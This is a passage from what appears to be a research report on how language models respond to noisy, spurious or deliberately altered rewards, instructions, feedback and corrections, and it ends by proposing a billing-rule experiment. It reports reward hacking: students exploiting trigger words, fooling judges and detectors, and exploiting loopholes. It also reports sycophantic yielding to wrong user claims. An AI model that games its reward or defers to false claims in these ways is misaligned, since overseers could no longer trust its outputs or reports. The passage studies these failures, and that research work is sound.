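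Systematic false positives were far more harmful. In one set of runs, the verifier gave a point to any response that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The students given "Certainly" began mostly sound solutions with the word, and once nearly every response earned a point, they had little left to learn from. The students given "python" began writing code they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number.

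Measuring $J$ at the start of training would not have revealed this problem. Suppose a student solves 20% of the sums and writes "python" in 5% of its responses, whether they are right or wrong. About 5% of wrong responses then earn a point by mistake, so $J$ is 0.95 and the verifier looks excellent. But responses with the word always earn 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average, so training favours the word. As the student uses it more, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls.

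To predict which words would do damage, the researchers defined the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the pattern, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage each response would have had with an accurate verifier. The value is positive if responses with the pattern tend to be better than average. In students trained with many different three-token triggers, common patterns with a negative value led to collapse. Patterns with a positive value tended to produce a plateau, even when they were rare at first. Rare patterns with a negative value usually faded away, because correct answers still earned points and the student learned those instead.

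The last result matters for corrections because a deliberate correction is a rare behaviour with a negative conditional advantage under the old answer key. If a company rewards rounded-down answers but keeps rewarding standard ones, the rounding will probably fade before the student learns it. To teach the rounding, the company would have to stop rewarding the standard answer.

The overall error rate was a poor guide in other ways too. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, accuracy stopped improving early. When it accepted close answers on only one side of the right one, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the students ended up worse. One-sided errors teach the student to overestimate or underestimate because they don't partly cancel as errors in both directions do.

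Gupta and Joshi report similar collapses with verifiers that nobody had deliberately corrupted. One language model judge tended to approve responses that merely began like reasoning. A student trained against this judge ended up producing only the words "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the student learned to give empty answers, which could earn points.

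So the same kind of student can tolerate flips on 40% of its questions and still adopt a single quirk that the reward consistently favors. This shows that the student is sensitive to the reward, but it is little evidence that the student is sensitive to the supervisor's intent. A supervisor who wanted Python code could have used the same scores as one whose verifier favored it because of a bug, and the student would have learned the same thing from both. In this report's terms, such a student has high error adoption and high correction uptake, so its discrimination is close to zero.

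The OLMo model that fooled the language detector is an especially clear example. If a supervisor had really wanted answers in another language, the model would have received full reward without providing them.

Occasional accurate scores help only partly. When the researchers used the accurate verifier for one step in every ten, students that would otherwise have plateaued mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, most students kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

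### Improvement from random rewards

If students follow consistent rewards, a completely random reward should teach them nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported results that made many researchers doubt this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned a point | Gain in percentage points |
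|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The student improved almost as much whatever the supervisor rewarded, which looks like strong support for the prior reading. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of solutions, and it was right 60.9% of the time when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. After training on wrong or random rewards, it used code in over 90% of solutions.

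Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO favoured the habit of writing code. GRPO usually clips its updates, which limits how far each round of training can change the probability of a token. When scores are random, the average advantage is zero, but they show that clipping still makes already likely behaviour slightly more likely on average. When they removed clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

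The gains depended heavily on the model, because reinforcing a model's existing behavior helps only if that behavior is good. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models improved little or got worse with random or wrong ones.

#### The dispute over contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain came from adapting to a chat format that had initially lowered its score.

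To get a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the Qwen model on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, for which $J$ is −1, quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability. The model had seemed insensitive to its rewards on MATH-500, but on the new problems it responded to them as the theory predicts.

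Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5 models in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and came to a similar view. They identify a group of middle layers that triggers recall of memorised answers under spurious rewards, and later layers that adjust to the shortcut. As training went on, the answers became more predictable to the model, but its handling of the questions got worse.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines the conflicting results on random rewards and offers a rival explanation besides contamination. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, that gains also occur outside the Qwen family, and that model strength matters more. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident. The studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping,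 and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

#### Wrong answers that were right

The gain from wrong answers has a simpler flaw, which is that some of those answers were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a sample of 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program sometimes failed to recognise an answer in a different format. With the help of a stronger model, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that were really wrong.

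They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. This time, models rewarded for matching wrong answers scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower on three sets of benchmarks than models rewarded for matching correct ones, and no better than models rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. So the wrong answers seem to have taught the model how to format a reply but nothing useful about mathematics.

The effect of training on wrong answers depends partly on whether the student can reproduce them. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong answers came from the model itself, which could easily produce them again. The student earned 149% more reward with the wrong answer key than with the correct one, meaning it matched the wrong answers about two and a half times as often as a student with the correct key matched the right ones. Because the mistakes agreed with the student's prior, this experiment can't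 show how it would treat a correction that contradicted that prior.

When Zhu and Kang instead used random whole numbers as the answer key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This drop would not have happened if the student had fallen back on its prior.

Human mistakes can also make trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the original dataset were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. The errors come from ambiguous questions and misread databases, so they are probably less random than coin tosses and are closer to what a human supervisor would produce.

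### Identical rewards, different students

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses random rewards as a measurement tool. If the rewards contain no information, any improvement must come from something else, such as the student or the prompt.

If each reward is a coin toss that doesn't depend on the prompt, the response or the earlier training, it has zero mutual information with the correctness of the response. In the formal proof, two training runs have the same coin tosses but different definitions of a correct answer. Training never uses the definition, so the two runs are identical at every step.

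Their main experiment compares two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7B model OLMo-2. One is from the end of pretraining, and the other is from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully chosen text. Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write solutions to newly generated arithmetic problems, attached random rewards to the solutions, and trained both checkpoints on the same material. They repeated this 16 times, and the table shows the average gain in percentage points.

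| Source of the solutions | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from the same solutions and rewards. In one run, its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% after training on solutions by the earlier checkpoint, which had been right only 2.5% of the time. The difference came from what each checkpoint had already learned. It can't be explained by the quality of the solutions, which were the same for both, or by memorised benchmarks, since the problems were new.

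The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy never rose above 23%. Specifying the kind of task was apparently enough to draw out an ability the model already had.

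When they compared correct and random rewards across the model's development, they found three stages:

- Early in pretraining, the model was *dormant*. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 0.4 points and random ones by 0.5.
- By the end of pretraining, it was *receptive*. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points, from 2.5%, and random ones by only 4.3.
- Early in mid-training, it was *autodidactic*, or self-taught. Random rewards alone raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

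The third stage is less solid than the other two. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the 26.8-point gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. This instability fits what Wu and colleagues saw on clean arithmetic.

#### What these gains say about corrections

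A student that improves under random rewards may still respond to a supervisor's correction. A random reward has a $J$ of zero, so it contains no instruction for the student to follow or ignore. Any change in the student has to come from the prior, the prompt, chance or a bias in the training method. An informative reward adds another push, and the experiment with random rewards doesn't measure how the student responds to it.

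Comparing random rewards with correct ones doesn't settle the question either, because the model's prior also favours correct answers. The informative comparison is with a reward that pushes the model away from its prior.

Shao and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for the same model. When they gave a point only to responses containing the word "python", the model wrote code in over 99% of its answers within 20 steps. This is a mild test because the reward increased a habit the model already had. The model's accuracy also improved, whereas learning to use the same word ruined the students in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Both kinds of student followed the reward, but they differed in how well they could reason in code.

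A stronger test used an OLMo model that wrote code in 98% of its solutions and was less accurate when it did. The model got worse when it was rewarded for the answer format alone. Shao and colleagues then rewarded a response only if it also avoided the word "python", and accuracy rose by 8.9 points. The model probably moved away from its very strong habit of writing code because the reward penalised it. But this change also improved its answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the supervisor wanted something that is wrong by the student's own standards.

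One of Gupta and Joshi's conclusions does favour the prior reading, namely that a strong prior can override the predictions based on $J$. If random rewards can move a model by 20 points, the same forces might outweigh a weak reward in the opposite direction. It is an open question how strong a consistent reward must be to overcome them.

### Rules the student never tries

Even a strong, perfectly accurate reward can fail to teach a rule, because the verifier can only score what the student writes. If a behaviour has probability $q$ in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

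$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Probability per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% |
| 0.05 | 56.0% | 96.2% | almost 100% |

Suppose a student rounds down at every step in one attempt out of a thousand. There is a 98.4% chance that none of its 16 attempts at a billing problem does this. In that case, if the answer key follows the company's rule, all 16 attempts score 0, and the student learns nothing from the problem.

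This makes slips and deliberate rules harder to tell apart than they are in ordinary fine-tuning. With a label of $112.00, the student can at least see what answer the supervisor wants, whereas a score of 0 shows only that $112.05 was not accepted. The student would also score 0 on every attempt if the answer key contained a typing error, such as $121.05, so it can't distinguish the two cases until it happens to try rounding down.

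Neither the typing error nor the rule has any effect, because the student never produces the responses they would reward. A student can therefore appear robust to mistakes in its rewards simply because it never encounters them. Gupta and Joshi describe faulty tests for Python programs that accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the student didn't learn to exploit the fault over 800 steps.

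Across 200 affected billing problems with 16 attempts each, a behaviour with probability 0.001 would still occur about three times. GRPO gives a single success among 16 attempts an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the 15 failures −0.26, so a lucky discovery has a large effect. With enough problems and training, the model could learn a rare rule.

But a rare behaviour would take hold slowly. In Rad and colleagues' simplest model, with an accurate verifier, a behaviour with probability 0.001 grows about 4,000 times more slowly than one with probability 0.5, and a behaviour with probability 0.05 grows about 12 times more slowly. A behaviour with probability zero never grows. They conclude that this kind of training can strengthen ways of reasoning that a model already has, but can't reliably take it beyond them.

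Developers commonly drop problems that the starting model rarely solves, which makes this worse. Under the company's answer key, the student would solve almost none of the problems affected by the rounding rule. Developers would drop those problems as too difficult, removing the correction before training began.

Experiments show that students can find some flaws in a verifier and miss others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Students discovered six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. They tended to take longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. The Qwen model that was banned from using English had an alternative because it could already write Chinese.

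When a student fails to learn a rewarded rule, the first thing to check is how often it tried the rule. A student that never tried it has received no usable evidence of what the supervisor wanted, so its failure could reflect either disregard for that intent or a lack of opportunity to learn it.

A supervisor can raise the starting probability by showing the student worked examples before reinforcement learning. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers accidentally did this with an unwanted behaviour when they fine-tuned six models on reasoning traces, 1.2% of which exploited a loophole in the scoring. Two of the models began exploiting the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four exploited it little or not at all, so even a demonstrated behaviour that earns full marks doesn't always become common.

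## Instructions and corrections that contradict what a model expects

If the student never tries a rule, the supervisor can state it in a written instruction. For example, a company could write in the prompt that the model should round down to the cent at every step, even though this differs from standard arithmetic. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its prior and follows the instruction only if the instruction outweighs that prior.

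It is easier to see that a model has ignored a supervisor's intent when the supervisor has stated it. But a model's failure to follow an instruction suggests insensitivity to that intent only if the model understood the instruction and could have followed it.

### Helpful repairs

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks that language models get worse at as they get larger. In four of the eleven winning tasks, the prompt conflicts with what models learn in pretraining. Two of these four especially resemble a supervisor's correction.

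In the first, Resisting Correction, the prompt is an instruction to repeat text that contains a slip such as "prios" for "priors". Scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two spellings. Small models usually kept the misspelling, as instructed, while larger ones fixed it more often. Fixing it is usually helpful, since people who type "prios" nearly always mean "priors", but it would ruin an exact quotation or a list of common misspellings.

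The prompt is somewhat ambiguous. The demonstration sentences in the published example contain no mistakes, so they fit both exact copying and correcting mistakes, and only the word "repeat" favours exact copying. The small models' success also isn't good evidence that they understood the instruction better, because a model that copies everything would get a perfect score.

Failures on the second task, Redefine, are harder to excuse. One prompt redefines π as 462, which nobody would do by accident, and asks the model whether the first digit of π is 4 or 3. In every series of models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the series ended at or below chance.

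Training models to be helpful didn't reliably fix this. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in two model series fine-tuned on people's ratings of responses. That would make sense if raters prefer tidy text.

In another winning task, which resembles the billing example, models must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. The correct answer is 94000, but some larger models consistently chose 93786.33, which has two decimal places. They may simply have misread the question as the more familiar one about rounding to decimal places.

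In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again. Resisting Correction was one of the six, although the largest model did little or no better on it than the smallest. Accuracy on Redefine kept falling, but adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline and raised the largest model's accuracy, so that model could follow at least some redefinitions it had ignored when given only the instruction.

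### Demonstrations with flipped labels

A supervisor can also contradict what a model expects using only examples. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class with every label reversed, so that positive reviews were labeled negative and negative reviews positive. Averaged over several datasets, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 classified 90.3% of new items correctly when the examples had correct labels. When the labels were reversed, its answers matched the true labels only 22.5% of the time, so it followed the reversal in more than three quarters of cases. Reversing the labels hardly changed the answers of smaller models.

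This seems to conflict with Redefine, where larger models stuck to their priors more. The amount of evidence may explain the difference, since 32 consistent examples are harder to dismiss as slips than one sentence. But like the consistent billing labels, the examples don't show whether the reversal is deliberate. A model that follows them would also follow labels that a supervisor had reversed by mixing up two columns in a spreadsheet.

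Instruction tuning strengthened the prior here too. With reversed labels, ordinary PaLM models fell as low as 31% accuracy, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

#### An override rate that has to be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran a similar experiment on eight smaller models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters and up to eight examples. The paper concludes that such models cannot override the usual meanings of labels, mainly because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y^*(x)$ the true label and $\phi$ the rule that changes the labels, this rate is

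$$P\left[f(x)=y^*(x)\ \text{and}\ f(x)=\phi(y^*(x))\right]$$

The rule changes every label, so $y^*(x)$ and $\phi(y^*(x))$ always differ, and no answer can equal both. The rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the reversed labels perfectly, so it is not evidence about the models.

After seeing eight examples with reversed labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the reversed labels on 52.6% of film reviews. Without examples, the same model was 90.4% accurate, so it would have matched them less than 10% of the time. The effect was large and still growing at eight examples. Accuracy on reviews fell by 5 to 10 points with one reversed example and by more than 40 with eight.

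With two possible labels, 52.6% is about what chance would give, so it doesn't show that the model learned the reversal. When the model sorted news by topic, 43.9% of its answers matched the true label, 20.8% matched the demonstrated one, and 35.3% matched neither, which looks more like confusion than reliance on the prior.

On one dataset, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, examples with reversed labels raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. The model evidently learned something about the task from the examples without adopting their labels.

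### Overriding a condition the model has understood

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether such models notice when a familiar problem has changed. They altered 84 competition math problems and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. One model decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the original puzzle.

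To find out whether models had understood the change, Jang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution reflected the stated conditions. The table shows the results on the puzzles for models with and without long reasoning.

| Model | Condition understood, without | Condition understood, with | Correct, without | Correct, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
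| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 96.3% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80.0% | 97.3% | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 94.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case. It solved two thirds of the puzzles without long reasoning but far fewer with it. It also understood the condition more often with long reasoning, so neither misunderstanding nor inability can explain the drop. But Gemini did equally well in both modes, and another Qwen reasoning model did somewhat better on the puzzles than the model it was paired with.

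Models often justified ignoring a condition by calling it a typo or a bad translation. This can be reasonable, since an odd word in a copy of a famous problem may well be a mistake. But one puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model dismissed that as a typo too. Writers seldom add a whole sentence like that by accident, so even a model that treats most oddities as mistakes should have believed it.

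Jang and colleagues then told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. On the altered problems from one mathematics competition, three versions of this hint raised its accuracy from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. The margins of error are wide, but even the best result is far below the model's 72.8% on the original problems. Cutting its reasoning short raised accuracy on the altered problems more, to 51.5%, but lowered accuracy on the originals to 28.7%.

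### Instructions that go against habits

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask for things models rarely see in post-training. Some ask for code without comments, text with a fixed number of typing errors, or answers to ten easy questions with exactly five correct. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in English, at 75.7%, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%.

The overall score combines different abilities. Most questions test whether a model follows an unusual instruction, but "question correction" tests whether it notices the supervisor's mistake. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must calculate how many they make together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good reply would point out that none of them is correct.

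| Model (English questions) | Overall | Deliberately wrong answers | Question correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7% | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2% | 90.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6% | 32.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2% | 58.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 40.3% | 21.9% | 34.8% |

Claude 4 Opus and GPT-OSS-120B have similar overall scores but nearly opposite strengths. Claude readily gave wrong answers on request but often accepted faulty questions. GPT-OSS was better at catching faulty questions but much worse at giving wrong answers on request.

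*Inverse IFEval* reports that thinking helps, and the overall scores support this, but the thinking version of Qwen3-235B was much worse than the non-thinking version at question correction. The same was true of a smaller Qwen3 model, and of both models in Chinese. Thinking seems to have made these models follow the prompt more closely, whether or not the prompt was right.

Jang and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3, which was less faithful to the prompt when it reasoned at length. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can easily check an explicit demand, such as leaving out comments, while long reasoning about a strange condition gives it more chances to explain the condition away. The evidence for this is mixed. On the benchmark's altered versions of classic problems, thinking lowered the larger Qwen3 model's score in English but raised it in Chinese.

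### Feedback on a wrong answer

Feedback is a more direct form of correction because it identifies the model's mistakes. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer. It could see the correct answer and sometimes a full solution.

The models usually improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stopped 15–25 percentage points below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the sound feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3–8 points.

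The models did use some of the feedback. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points higher than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. Another model classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and attributed 62.8–100% of them to "feedback resistance", depending on the dataset. This label covers any failure to use clear feedback, so on hard mathematics it probably includes cases where the model couldn't carry out the steps.

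The multiple-choice questions are better evidence of a failure to update. A model that never repeats a rejected answer to a four-option question will be right by the fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options instead. Accuracy rose when the researchers generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried, but it still fell short of the target.

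A strong prior doesn't fully explain this behaviour. In tests on some of the models, confident answers were no harder to correct than hesitant ones, and answers about famous people and places were no harder to correct than others. The questions on which a model kept its original answer despite correction also varied between models.

One of the tasks resembles the billing rule. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but when the rules changed to a version of hexadecimal (base 16) arithmetic, no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. Inability may explain much of this failure, rather than a habit of standard arithmetic too strong to break, because the model giving feedback also understood the new rules poorly.

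#### Revisions with and without feedback

A more recent study is more encouraging. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good responses and asked models to improve the responses, with or without feedback on the error. They made the same comparison using responses and feedback from real conversations. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

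| Model | Responses | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback reduced Gemini's failures on inserted errors from 13.7% to 4.4%. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because the automatic verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones.

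Most of these corrections addressed mistakes, which a model's prior usually favours fixing. The researchers left out feedback that applied only to one user, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed many of the cases where a supervisor wants something the model couldn't have guessed.

They also found that an automatic judge often failed to prefer revisions that fixed an error. They picked out cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the one with the fix in 54.6% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. Reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge like this could train a model to ignore users' corrections.

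### Accepting wrong suggestions and false premises

Models also change their answers when they shouldn't. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models factual multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it eight times, for example by asking whether it was sure or telling it most people disagreed.

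GPT-5.1 abandoned its correct answer at least once in 33 of 578 conversations, or 6%. Claude 4.5 did so in 347 of 664, or 52%, although it often returned to the right answer later. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. *PARROT* (2025) reports a similar spread between models. GPT-5 followed 4% of false assertions, and the most compliant model followed them at about 20 times that rate.

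Some of these changed answers reflect ignorance more than deference. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which tests models on engineering problems, notes that raw scores overstate sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) in weaker models, because those models couldn't solve some of the problems even without pressure from a user. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a case as true sycophancy only if the model had answered correctly before the user pressured it. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by challenging only correct answers. But every challenge in their study was wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly.

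Models can also fail to correct a false claim when nobody argues for it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims presented alone but only 10.0% of those inside a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 99.0% and 68.3%.

The models could evidently recognise most of the errors, so ignorance can't explain the difference. When the researchers adjusted the internal activations of a smaller Qwen model, without teaching it any new facts, its correction rate rose from 0% to as much as 58.2%. But the prompts discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that said nothing was partly following instructions. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, so the failure rate for a single request may be lower.

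These two studies suggest that yielding to a supervisor is not a single trait. GPT-5.1 was among the hardest models to talk out of a right answer, but it let through the largest share of false claims. Claude did badly on the first test but comparatively well on the second.

Newer models still have this problem. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with requests for study materials or academic papers about false statements. The models objected in 65.3% of replies. Many objections were indirect, and 29.4% of all replies mixed objection with agreement. A reader could easily miss such corrections.

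### Whether the same models resist good corrections and accept bad ones

The evidence so far comes mostly from separate tests of stubbornness and sycophancy, but *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares useful and harmful updating in the same models. It measures how often a model adopts a position when a user endorses it, and how often it adopts the same position when a source described as reliable does. In half the questions, the model starts with a wrong answer and the endorsed position is correct.

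The two rates rose and fell together in both leading commercial models and openly available ones. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy mentioned only the user, yet reducing sycophancy tended to make models update less from reliable sources too. We would expect this if models differ mainly in how easily they change their minds and much less in how well they judge when to do so. Reducing error adoption by making models change their minds less easily also reduces correction uptake, so it may not make them any better at telling errors from corrections.

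Models can accept a user's false claim and then resist the user's correction in the same conversation. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) tested this in models that answer questions about videos. Their average score for accepting the correction was 22.75 when the user had misled them with a strongly worded falsehood, but only 4.26 when the user had explicitly asked them to endorse the falsehood.

#### Training a model to do both

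Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train better judgement. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn, producing a tree of conversations. Each reply scored a point if it gave the correct answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using examples of accepting persuasion, examples of resisting it, or an equal mix of both.

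The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The first column gives the share of cases in which an adversary persuaded the model of something false. The other columns give its accuracy on trivia before and after a user asked whether it was sure.

| Extra training | Persuaded of a falsehood | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
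| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training a model only to resist persuasion made it hard to mislead but also stubborn, and its accuracy before any challenge fell sharply in some runs. Balanced training did nearly as well against misinformation without these problems. It raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9% on a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments. Reducing sycophancy therefore doesn't have to make a model more stubborn, at least on trivia.

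Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the balanced model relied on its prior for these decisions, switching answers when it assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low one to its current answer. How confident the other speaker sounded made little difference. This rule works well for trivia, where the more plausible answer is usually correct. On the billing problem, it would favour $112.05 over the company's $112.00, because standard arithmetic is the more plausible method. A model trained this way could score well on accepting and resisting persuasion and still reject a deliberate correction.

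To accept the company's answer, the model would have to consider who was making the correction, why, and how plausible it was. Models do respond to some information of this kind. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that they objected less often to a false statement when the user said it came from a textbook than when the user said it came from a friend. Trusting the textbook more led to more errors in that experiment because the statement was false. But giving more weight to authoritative sources would help a model that had to decide whether an odd billing rule came from the company's accounting manual or from a customer who had misremembered it.

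## Experiments that could separate the two readings

An experiment that compares mistakes with corrections has a design problem. If the two have the same form, the student needs added information to tell them apart, such as a note about where the labels came from, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. If their forms differ, the student may learn the corrections and drop the mistakes simply because the corrections are easier to learn.

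### What regularity does without any intent

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this effect of form in small models trained from scratch, which had no pretrained prior. Each mathematics problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, the correct solution got 48.8%, so the model didn't favour it. Smaller models trained on the same data didn't favour correct solutions even when the errors were random.

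The scoring method matters here. The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution. If an error can take ten forms, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its data gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong form 5%, and it wins every comparison. Krestnikov instead added up all the wrong forms:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

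A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure. On the usual test, the 86-million-parameter model appeared to prefer the correct solution 87.4% of the time. A billing experiment that compared the standard answer with one specific error would overstate the student's robustness in the same way.

Krestnikov also kept the set of possible false answers fixed and changed only how they were selected for the training data. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the selection was random and 43.4% when it depended on one visible digit. The correct answer was still more probable than the false answer selected by the digit, and Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the model had moved towards the false answers or had just become less confident. The effects are modest and come from only two to four training runs per condition, but they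 are enough to show that a student can treat scattered and consistent errors differently without any representation of what a supervisor wants.

### A factorial experiment on the billing rule

The following experiment and its predictions are this report's own proposal. The factorial design independently varies whether the deviations follow a rule, how a note describes them, and whether the student's prior opposes the rule, giving 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions.

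Every condition uses the earlier billing example, with 1,000 problems and 200 labels that depart from standard arithmetic. Each prompt explains two methods: the exact method, which uses standard arithmetic, and the rounding method, which rounds down to the cent after every step. For the 50 discounted items, the exact method gives $112.05 and the rounding method gives $112.00. The student must work out what the firm's invoice should show.

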